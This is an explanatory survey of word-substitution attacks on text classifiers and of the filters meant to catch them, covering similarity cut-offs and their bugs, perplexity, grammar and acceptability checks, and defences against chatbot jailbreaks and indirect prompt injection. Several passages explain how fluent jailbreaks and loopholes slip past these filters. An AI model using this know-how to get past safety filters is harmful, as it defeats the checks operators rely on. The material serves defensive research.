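TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack all measure closeness in meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns English text into 512 numbers. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe two versions in *Universal Sentence Encoder*. The faster one averages the vectors of the words and of neighbouring word pairs, then passes the average through a neural network. The other computes a vector for each word that reflects the words around it, then adds these vectors up. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the two versions' scores had correlations with the ratings of 0.72 and 0.78 respectively.

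Both versions combine many words into one vector, which helps explain why changing a single word has so little effect. Take the sentence "It was the best film that I saw last year", which has ten words, and change "best" to "worst". As a simplification, suppose that the encoder just adds up one vector per word, and that each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to those of the other words in the sentence. If $c$ is the cosine between the old word and the new one, the similarity of two $n$-word sentences that differ in one word is

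$$\frac{(n-1) + c}{n} = 1 - \frac{1-c}{n}.$$

Ordinary embeddings give opposites similar vectors. Suppose $c$ is 0.6 for "best" and "worst", and swapping one for the other gives a sentence similarity of 0.96. One harmless synonym with a $c$ of 0.8 would give 0.98, but two would also give 0.96, so no cut-off could accept the sentence with two harmless changes and reject the one with the opposite meaning.

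Longer texts make this worse. If "worst" pointed in exactly the opposite direction to "best", the similarity would be 0.8 for a ten-word text and 0.9 for a twenty-word text. According to a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the encoder's output becomes more "diluted" as the text gets longer. Real encoders do more than add up vectors and could learn to give "best" extra weight, but tests described below suggest that they don't do so reliably.

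### Matching words and testing implication

BERTScore, which Guo and colleagues used as a penalty, matches words individually instead of combining them into one vector. It then averages the matches, so it has much the same problem with a single bad substitution, even though word matching seems better suited to catching one. If the nine unchanged words in the example match their own copies perfectly and "worst" matches "best" at 0.8, a plain average is 0.98. The actual score also depends on how much the new word alters the vectors of the words around it, and on any extra weight for rare words.

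Mutual entailment doesn't have this problem, because the sentence with "worst" contradicts the one with "best" however many other words they share. It also depends on direction, whereas the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order. "Many rooms have balconies" implies "Some rooms have balconies", but not the reverse, so a mutual entailment test would reject that substitution, which BERT-Attack made. Google Research's *Advances in Semantic Textual Similarity* explains that the encoder's developers trained it partly on entailment examples because entailment differs from simple equivalence. The encoder's similarity score still can't show which of two sentences implies the other.

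In an entailment test, a person or another model gives two verdicts, one for each direction. The test ignores tone and register, so it would accept "Am I gonna compare thee" in a sonnet. It is also stricter than some definitions of validity require, since it would reject a change from "dreadful" to "mediocre" that leaves a review's label unchanged. The verdicts can also be wrong. SECA's checker, for example, approved many pairs that human annotators did not consider equivalent.

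### Published cut-offs

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists the settings of eight attacks, seven of which are in the table below. CLARE chooses words with a masked language model, and A2T can use either counter-fitted vectors or BERT. TFAdjusted, by Morris and colleagues, is a stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Text compared | Other limits |
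|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | None | None | No stop words |
| BERT-Attack | None | 0.2 | Whole text | At most 40% of words changed |
| CLARE | None | 0.7 | 15-word window | None listed |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window | Part of speech |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15-word window | Part of speech |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | 15-word window | Part of speech |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15-word window | Part of speech, grammar checker |

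Some of these figures differ from those in the original papers. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's word cut-off as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers examined the released code, ran tests and concluded that it was 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 allows word vectors to be up to 60 degrees apart, instead of about 46.

TextAttack also chose the 0.2 similarity cut-off for BERT-Attack. A comment in its code quotes one of the attack's creators, who said they generated all the altered texts first and then removed those with low similarity. They used cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like long film reviews and 0 to 0.2 for some inference tasks. TextAttack instead applies a fixed cut-off during the search. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, so this cut-off rejects very little.

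The same cut-off can be stricter with one sentence encoder than with another, because encoders spread their scores over different ranges. A2T uses a different encoder from the other attacks, so its cut-off of 0.9 isn't necessarily stricter than TextFooler's 0.878.

Researchers have generally chosen cut-offs by weighing quality against attack strength. The paper on TextBugger, an attack that mixes typos with synonyms, set a sentence cut-off of 0.8 for "a good trade-off between quality and strength", as quoted by TextAttack. Jin and colleagues give a similar reason for their word cut-off. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends basing cut-offs on human ratings, a change that lowered success rates by more than 70 percentage points.

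### One cut-off with three values

TextFooler's sentence cut-off appears in different places as 0.5, 0.841 and 0.878. All three describe the same angle between two sentence vectors. Cer and colleagues found that a similarity based on the angle worked better on average than the cosine, so they used

$$\text{angular similarity} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi},$$

where $c$ is the cosine and $\arccos(c)$ is the angle in radians. Dividing by $\pi$ puts the result between 0 and 1. TextFooler's code leaves out the division and computes $1 - \arccos(c)$. When a user asked about this on GitHub, a site for sharing code, the reply was that the line came from the encoder's official code.

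The attack requires this score to be at least 0.5, so the angle can be at most 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.878. With the missing division by $\pi$ restored, the same cut-off is an angular similarity of $1 - 0.5/\pi$, or 0.841.

In TextAttack's version of BAE, the cut-off doesn't match the similarity measure. BAE's code builds on TextFooler's and uses a cut-off of 0.8, which allows an angle of 0.2 radians. TextAttack's developers used the same conversion to correctly turn this into an angular similarity of 0.936, but their code applies 0.936 to the plain cosine.

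| Setting | Largest angle | Cosine | Angular similarity | Score without dividing by π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 28.6° | 0.878 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| BAE, original code | 11.5° | 0.980 | 0.936 | 0.8 |
| BAE in TextAttack | 20.6° | 0.936 | 0.886 | 0.641 |

TextAttack's version therefore allows almost twice the angle that the original code did. It is still stricter than the attack described in Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper, which sets the threshold at a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of 36.9 degrees.

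### Which text goes into the comparison

Most of these attacks compare only a 15-word window, made up of the changed word and seven words on either side, rather than the whole text. This makes the score more sensitive to the change. In the simplified model above, replacing "best" with "worst" gives a similarity of 0.973 within a 15-word window and 0.998 across a 215-word review, the average length of the long film reviews that Jin and colleagues used. Chiang and Lee also measured higher similarities with whole texts than with windows, so a cut-off of 0.878 is stricter for a window.

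Because each score covers only the text around the latest change, an attack could make many passing changes throughout a long review without ever comparing the finished review with the original.

Short texts may not be checked effectively. In TextFooler and BAE, as TextAttack implements them, any text shorter than the window automatically scores 1. One of BAE's creators told TextAttack's developers that the original attack used a cut-off of 0.1 for such texts, which almost any text would pass. Sentences in the two inference datasets that Jin and colleagues attacked average 8 and 11 words, so the check may have had no effect on many of them.

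Jin and colleagues left it unclear whether TextFooler compares each new version with the original or with the previous one. TextAttack's implementation uses the previous version, although Chiang and Lee list the attack as using the original. Comparing with the previous version can allow a large drift from the original. If two successive changes each turn a passage's vector by 28.6 degrees, the result can be up to 57.3 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.54. Both steps pass a cut-off of 0.878, but a direct comparison with the original would fail at that distance.

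### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined the words that attacks substitute. They began with PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS doesn't distinguish between these senses, so it may try replacing "recommend" with "urge" in the review "I highly recommend it".

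Chiang and Lee examined the 26,600 word substitutions in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model that sorts news stories by topic. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then checked whether WordNet listed the substitute under that sense. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as another tense. In one story about a poisoned politician, the attack changed the "blood" a scientist had analysed to "lineage".

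The 20.2% is a rough figure. In an appendix, Chiang and Lee sort the same 26,600 words with an extra category for substitutes that fit none of the groups, and the right-sense share drops to 16.2%. The program that identifies senses can also make mistakes, which could put a good synonym in the wrong group. But a synonym in the right sense may still not fit. For example, few people would write "I highly commend it". Chiang and Lee acknowledge such cases and treat a WordNet match as a minimum requirement.

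They then looked at attacks that don't use a dictionary. For each word that TextFooler had changed in the same news dataset, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources and sorted them into groups. The table gives the average number in each group:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
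| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, full sentence | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors did best, but they produced a synonym with the right sense for only about one changed word in five. For "private" in a headline about a private space team, the substitutes included "confidentiality", "camera" and "soldier". Chiang and Lee consider the words in the last column mostly unrelated to the original, but they didn't ask people to rate them. Some would probably be acceptable. For example, BERT produced "announces" for "sets" in "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", which works well there even though the two words aren't generally synonyms.

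The attack has not yet applied its constraints to these candidates. The constraints are supposed to remove bad candidates, but the appendix suggests that they mostly fail to. TextFooler replaced roughly 49,500 words in its successful attacks on the BERT news classifier, and 0.8% of the replacements were right-sense synonyms, barely more than the 0.7% among the candidates from counter-fitted vectors. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because TextFooler considers 50 candidates per word and picks those that most reduce the classifier's confidence.

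### What the cut-offs fail to remove

Chiang and Lee tested whether any cut-off on the cosine similarity between word embeddings could separate right-sense synonyms from other substitutes. For a given cut-off, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all cut-offs. A perfect test scores 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

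| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A cut-off on word cosine removes antonyms and random words well. The antonym result is somewhat circular, because Mrkšić and colleagues took many of their antonym pairs from WordNet, which Chiang and Lee also used to find antonyms. Wrong-sense synonyms are much harder to remove, as expected when each word has only one vector. Other forms of the same word tend to score higher than true synonyms, so a stricter cut-off favours changes like "market" to "marketed", which usually break the grammar.

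Sentence similarity did no better. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news story, using one type of substitute at a time, and measured similarity within a 15-word window. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Other forms of the same word lowered it least. With random common words, average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, which would pass the cut-offs of BERT-Attack and CLARE. The scores for different types of substitute also overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

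Two stronger general-purpose encoders gave similar results. Two smaller models trained specifically on human similarity ratings distinguished antonyms from synonyms better, but the one A2T uses still couldn't reliably separate the right word sense from the wrong one. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders have not been trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which is the kind these attacks produce.

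TFAdjusted adds a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which should catch words in the wrong form. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes a sentence ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text. It missed the error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". TFAdjusted's high similarity cut-offs favour other forms of the same word, and its grammar checker often misses the resulting errors, which explains why its successful attacks contain phrases like "world oil marketed".

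### When the similarity model makes the mistake

A model used to check similarity can be fooled like any other model. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls an altered text a "second-order adversarial example" when the similarity model wrongly accepts it as having the same meaning. In one case, the task was to decide whether a statement followed from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the victim model's answer changed from "entailment" to "contradiction". The new answer is correct, but because the sentence encoder accepted the change, an ordinary evaluation would count it as the victim model's mistake.

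To measure how often similarity models score opposite meanings as similar, Morris attacked the models directly by replacing at least three words in a text with their antonyms. The attack succeeds if the similarity score stays above the cut-off. It uses a language model to exclude antonyms that are too unlikely in context. Morris also ran an ordinary synonym attack on nine classifiers, with the same similarity models as constraints, and repeated both attacks at many cut-offs.

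A good constraint should accept many successful synonym attacks before it accepts many antonym attacks. Morris varied the cut-off, plotted the success rate of synonym attacks against that of antonym attacks, and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 is the best possible result. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730, and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590. The encoder scored higher for all nine classifiers, though by only 0.001 for one of them. This was surprising because BERTScore agrees better with human judgments of machine translations and had outperformed sentence encoders on a test with pairs of very similar sentences. Morris concluded that the encoder was the better constraint but neither did especially well.

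At any cut-off, synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks. Morris took this as a sign that most adversarial examples reflect real errors by the victim model. The comparison doesn't establish that, because Morris counted every successful synonym attack as a real error. Like PWWS, the attack took synonyms from WordNet without checking their sense, and Chiang and Lee found that most of PWWS's substitutes had the wrong sense. The antonym attack was also harder, because it had to change at least three words while a synonym attack could succeed by changing one. Chiang and Lee add that the words Morris replaced with antonyms aren't necessarily the ones an attack on a classifier would change.

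## What fluency and grammar filters catch

The similarity scores described so far compare an altered text with its original. A deployed system usually doesn't have the original, so its filters can only check the incoming text. Fluency filters test how predictable the wording is, and grammar filters test whether the text follows the rules of the language.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

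$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, one divided by that is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is 4.47. A text whose tokens each had a probability of about 1 in 4.5 would get the same score.

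Now suppose an attack replaces the second word with an odd one, whose probability is 0.001 instead of 0.1. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity more than triples, to 14.1. In a 100-token text, the same swap multiplies perplexity by only $100^{1/100}$, or about 1.047. The true rise may be larger, because an odd word can also make the words after it less predictable, but a perplexity filter can easily miss one bad substitution in a long text.

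Windowed perplexity is meant to solve this problem by cutting the text into short chunks, scoring each one, and flagging the text if any chunk is over the cut-off. In a 10-token chunk, the same swap raises perplexity by 58%. But one unusual phrase, such as a name or a web address, is enough to get an ordinary text flagged.

### Calibrating a filter

To calibrate a filter, an operator first decides what share of ordinary texts the filter may wrongly flag. If that share is 1%, the operator can score 10,000 ordinary prompts and set the cut-off so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it. The operator then runs known attacks through the filter and measures how many it catches. This catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter can catch every attack by flagging every text.

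As with sentence encoders, a perplexity cut-off applies only to the model that produced the scores. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the texts used for calibration. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, with cut-offs that flagged 1% of human-written documents. When the researchers replaced words in those documents with synonyms, the rate stayed at 1% or below. When they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human-written documents, and two others flagged 81% and 62%.

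Even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Out of a million benign inputs, the filter flags 10,000. The table shows what happens if it also catches 90% of attacks, which is an invented figure:

| Attacks per million benign inputs | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
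| 30,000 | 27,000 | 10,000 | 73% |

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a range of 3% to 10% for the share of inputs in large deployment logs that were toxic or unsafe. The last row is close to the low end of that range. Most toxic or unsafe inputs are presumably ordinary rude or harmful messages, so the share altered to fool a model is probably much smaller.

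### The first perplexity filters for chatbots

In 2023, two groups tested perplexity filters against GCG, then a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse). GCG adds a string of tokens to the request. An optimiser chooses the tokens without regard to whether they make sense, so the string usually looks like gibberish.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's cut-off at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter would react to the added string and not to the request itself. Across five chatbots, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed when the filter scored the whole text, and none passed when it scored the text in 10-token windows.

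This method doesn't fix the false-alarm rate in advance, so Jain and colleagues measured it afterwards on ordinary instructions. The whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which chatbot's probabilities they used. They considered dropping about one query in ten untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

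Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and optimises for low perplexity too. These attacks almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and by then they worked about as well as making the request with no added string. They attributed this to the weakness of existing text optimisers and left open whether better ones would appear.

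Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

Since GCG prompts are long and the ordinary prompts with extreme scores were mostly short, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In the test set, it caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts that they counted as real attacks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because these had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

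### Grammar checkers

LanguageTool, the open-source checker that TFAdjusted uses, relies mainly on hand-written rules. According to *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language* (2018), it labels each word with its part of speech, then looks for sequences that match known errors. The review counted 1,614 rules for English. In the review's assessment, the tool is very precise but misses many errors because people have to write a rule for each kind. Morris and colleagues report that LanguageTool also uses statistics to find rare word sequences and perplexity to find commonly confused words.

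Word-substitution attacks often make errors that these rules cover. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic attack. Some of the errors are ones that people rarely make. Morris and colleagues counted them across 3,115 altered texts and their originals:

| Error | Example from an altered text | In originals | In altered texts |
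|---|---|---|---|
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "can't" and similar words | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Missing "are" or "were" | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |

A substitution can also be grammatical but make no sense. TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which breaks no rule about parts of speech.

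The checker misses many errors that people notice besides the wrong verb forms that Chiang and Lee tested. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while human readers said 40.6% contained errors not in the originals. Readers may count awkward wording as bad grammar, which could explain part of the gap.

When Morris and colleagues removed the grammar check from TFAdjusted, its success rate rose by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. TFAdjusted's strict similarity cut-offs had already ruled out most substitutions, so grammar checks may still be useful on their own.

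Grammar errors also don't prove that a machine altered a text. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared automated attacks with word substitutions that people made for the same purpose. The human substitutions increased the number of grammar errors in 34.7% of texts, while the automated attack that did so least often increased it in 22.4%.

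### Acceptability classifiers

An acceptability classifier learns from examples which sentences a native speaker would accept. The usual training set is CoLA, which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced. It contains more than 10,000 example sentences from linguistics publications, which the linguists who wrote them labelled acceptable or unacceptable. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) quotes "Betsy buttered the toast" as an acceptable sentence and "Betsy buttered at the toast" as an unacceptable one. A rule about parts of speech can't catch the second sentence without also rejecting "Betsy looked at the toast", but a classifier can learn how particular verbs behave.

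The classifier returns a probability that the sentence is acceptable, so researchers again have to choose a threshold. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) requires a probability of at least 0.5. The classifier in *RoMe* (2022), a method for scoring generated text, correctly judged 80.6% of CoLA sentences from publications that its training data did not cover. Most of the unacceptable sentences had a single clear fault, so the figure may not hold for film reviews or chatbot prompts.

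### Detecting the substitution itself

Some detectors look for signs that an attack has changed the words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. In long film reviews, the genetic attack's substitutes were typically about 16 times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced.

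Their detector reverses this process. It replaces rare words with more common words of similar meaning, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if confidence in the original prediction drops too far. In one example, PWWS had turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous" one, and the classifier labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector changed the two words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier labelled the text positive with 99.9% confidence.

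Mozes and colleagues set their detector's cut-off so that it would flag no more than 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set. On new texts, it flagged 9.3% of the unaltered long reviews and 11.4% of the short ones, and caught between 57% and 92% of successful attacks, depending on the attack and the dataset. An attacker could avoid detection by replacing words only with equally common ones, but in a preliminary test this restriction made the attacks considerably weaker.

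The detector in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) hides important words one at a time and measures how far the victim model's internal representation of the text moves. On average, the representations of altered texts moved about twice as far as those of ordinary texts. A classifier trained on these measurements was between 75.5% and 96.8% accurate across 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

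The detector did worse on some attacks it hadn't been trained on. When it was trained only on an attack that misspells words, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on BERT-Attack. When it was trained on BERT-Attack and tested on misspellings, it still scored 0.86.

### Fluent attacks on chatbots

Ge, Hu and Zhao found a substantial difference in perplexity between clean examples and word-substitution attacks, and built a defence on it. But even when the averages differ, the two groups can overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 texts before and after the BEAST attack, which adds tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. Average perplexity rose in only 9 of them. Perplexity also varied so much among ordinary texts that any cut-off would have produced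 many false alarms or many misses.

Google tested a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions for its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns that the filter can flag harmless code, web addresses and mathematics, much as Alon and Kamfonas had found two years earlier.

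Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a harder test from 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexity. The attacks came from five methods, several of which optimise for fluency. They measured each filter by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

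Whole-text perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on six chatbots. The matching guarantees a result near 0.5, so this doesn't show how the filter would do on ordinary traffic. Windowed perplexity still scored between 0.77 and 0.91 with the best window for each model, so an added string can be locally unusual even when the whole prompt looks normal. The best window was 1, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the model. Windows of 20 tokens did consistently worse because they mixed the added string with ordinary text.

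Their own detector avoids fixed windows. At each token it measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It subtracts a baseline taken from the chatbot's standing instructions, scales the result to give $Z_t$, and keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\, W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a cut-off. If the cut-off is 8, one token with a $Z_t$ of 3 doesn't trigger it, but eight tokens in a row with a $Z_t$ of 1 do. This method scored between 0.82 and 0.91, and beat or matched the best windowed filter on five of the six models. The improvement came mostly from the running total, since on one model the same procedure did even better with the token probabilities that perplexity uses.

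These attacks all add a string to an otherwise normal request, so the text changes where the two meet, which doesn't happen when someone writes the whole jailbreak fluently. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six models with a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

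The 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. A prompt that passes at the lowest cut-off must also pass at the four higher ones. Zero detections in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The prompts were also already in circulation, and nobody had optimised them against the filter. Pratap and colleagues report that the prompts' perplexity was at or below the normal range, so a cut-off low enough to catch them would also reject most ordinary traffic.

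### Predictable text can still be false or harmful

A perplexity filter measures how well a language model could have predicted the wording. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's scores for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A filter with a cut-off of 1,000 would accept the sentence with the opposite meaning and reject the harmless typo. It would also be poor at checking facts, since a false statement in ordinary wording can be more predictable than a true one that contains an unusual name. In Bethany and colleagues' study, the rewritten political claims had lower perplexity than the originals. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), adversarial documents about finance were more predictable than genuine ones.

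Predictability also doesn't show what the writer wants. Pratap and colleagues' prompts were harmful because of what they asked for, which a guard model can at least try to assess. Running a guard model on every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their detector as a first stage to select prompts for the guard model to check. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks with added strings, this avoided up to 42% of calls to one guard model without reducing its F1 score. But a fluent jailbreak that doesn't trigger the first stage would never reach the guard model.

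## Attacks that leave the model's answer looking plausible

If an attack gets past the filters on incoming text, whoever runs the system can still check the model's answer. Most automated checks on answers fall into five kinds. The table shows what each can catch in an invented case, where a visitor asks a museum's chatbot when the museum closes on Sundays and the correct answer is 5 p.m.

| Check | What it tests | Catches | Misses |
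|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Length, layout, repeated phrases | "Sunday Sunday Sunday Sunday" | "It closes at 8 p.m." |
| Refusal or empty answer | Stock phrases, missing text | "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | "Sunday hours can vary, so please confirm them." |
| Fluency | Perplexity, grammar | "Museum the closing five Sunday at" | "It closes at 8 p.m." |
| Agreement with sources | Whether the source documents support each claim | "8 p.m.", if the documents list 5 p.m. | "8 p.m.", if an attacker has planted a document with that time |
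| Comparison with a reference | Match with a known correct answer | Any answer that doesn't give 5 p.m. | Errors in the reference or in the comparison |

Comparing the answer with a reference is the strongest of these checks, but it is mostly limited to testing because the museum won't have a correct answer stored for every question the chatbot could be asked.

A source check can also pass an answer that contains almost no information. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for factual accuracy, gives an example in which a user asks why a company's revenue fell. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's report supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't answer the question. The benchmark therefore has model judges check separately whether each response addresses the request, and counts those that don't as inaccurate.

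### Measuring both sides of a translation

Translation researchers were early to distinguish damage to the input from damage to the output. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, pointed out that earlier evaluations of attacks on translation systems had mostly measured only how much worse the translation became. By that standard, an attack could succeed by changing the original sentence's meaning. They proposed that an adversarial example should keep its meaning in the source language but lose it in the translation.

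Let $a$ be the similarity between a reference translation and the model's translation of the original sentence, and let $b$ be the similarity between the same reference and its translation of the altered sentence. The loss in the output is the relative fall:

$$d = \frac{a - b}{a},$$

or zero if the similarity didn't fall. The attack's success score adds $s$, the similarity of the two source sentences:

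$$S = s + d.$$

A score above 1 means the translation lost more similarity than the source did. Suppose the translation's similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.15, a relative loss of 0.75. If the altered source is 0.85 similar to the original, $S$ is 1.60 and the attack succeeds. If the source similarity is 0.20, $S$ is 0.95 and the attack fails, because the source lost 0.80 and the translation lost 0.75.

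In one example, the attack scrambled letters in three words of a French sentence, such as "dierctement" for "directement". The source similarity was 80.89 out of 100 and the output lost 84.06% of its score, so $S$ was about 1.65. But the entire translation was "de plus.", two words of untranslated French, which a simple check on length or language would catch. The criterion measures lost meaning and doesn't require the output to look plausible.

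Another example shows the limits of the score, chrF, which counts short runs of characters that two texts share. The system had translated a French sentence as "This was in July 1969." After the attack misspelled two words, the translation became "This is. in 1969." The month was gone, yet the measured loss was zero. The reference began "This is from July", so the matching "This is" probably made up for the missing month.

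Because $S$ is a sum, severe damage to the translation can also make up for a poorly preserved source. Guo and colleagues' penalties allow a similar trade-off. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source preservation and translation damage separately.

To choose an automatic similarity score, they compared three candidates with human ratings. Ratings ran from 0, for completely different meanings or a meaningless sentence, to 5, for two well-formed sentences with the same meaning. Two people rated each of 900 French source pairs and 1,200 English output pairs, and a third settled any disagreement.

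| Score | What it compares | Correlation, French | Correlation, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Exact sequences of words | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | Words, including synonyms and shared stems | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | Short runs of characters | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even the correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. For scrambled letters alone, the correlation fell to 0.383.

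A chrF cut-off of 78 would keep 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, but that percentage doesn't show how many bad pairs would also pass.

Michel and colleagues then compared three attacks that each changed three words. Only the letter-scrambling attack had an average score consistently above 1. On one French-to-English system it scored 1.10, compared with 1.00 for unrestricted substitutions and 0.93 for substitutions limited to a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding. Readers would notice the scrambled words. Training the system on scrambled text reduced the average loss from 23.6% to 15.7% and barely changed its translations of ordinary text.

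### Fluent translations of something else

Translation systems also produce fluent errors without an attacker. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested systems on subjects outside their training data. Human raters found that 35% of the neural systems' translations were fluent but failed to convey the source, compared with 4% for older statistical systems. Users may not notice such errors. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) found that people reacted more strongly to translations that read badly than to translations with the wrong meaning.

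*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) tested which automated checks catch these errors. Professional translators labelled 3,415 German-to-English translations that various checks had marked as suspicious, and found 294 hallucinations, which are translations with content detached from the source. In one, a sentence about opening the windows of a hotel room and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

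A rule that flags repeated phrases caught 32 of the 86 hallucinations that consisted of repetition and none of the 208 fluent ones. COMET-QE, a model that scores a translation against its source without a reference, missed almost all the translations that had nothing to do with the source. COMET, a related model that also uses a reference, caught more hallucinations overall.

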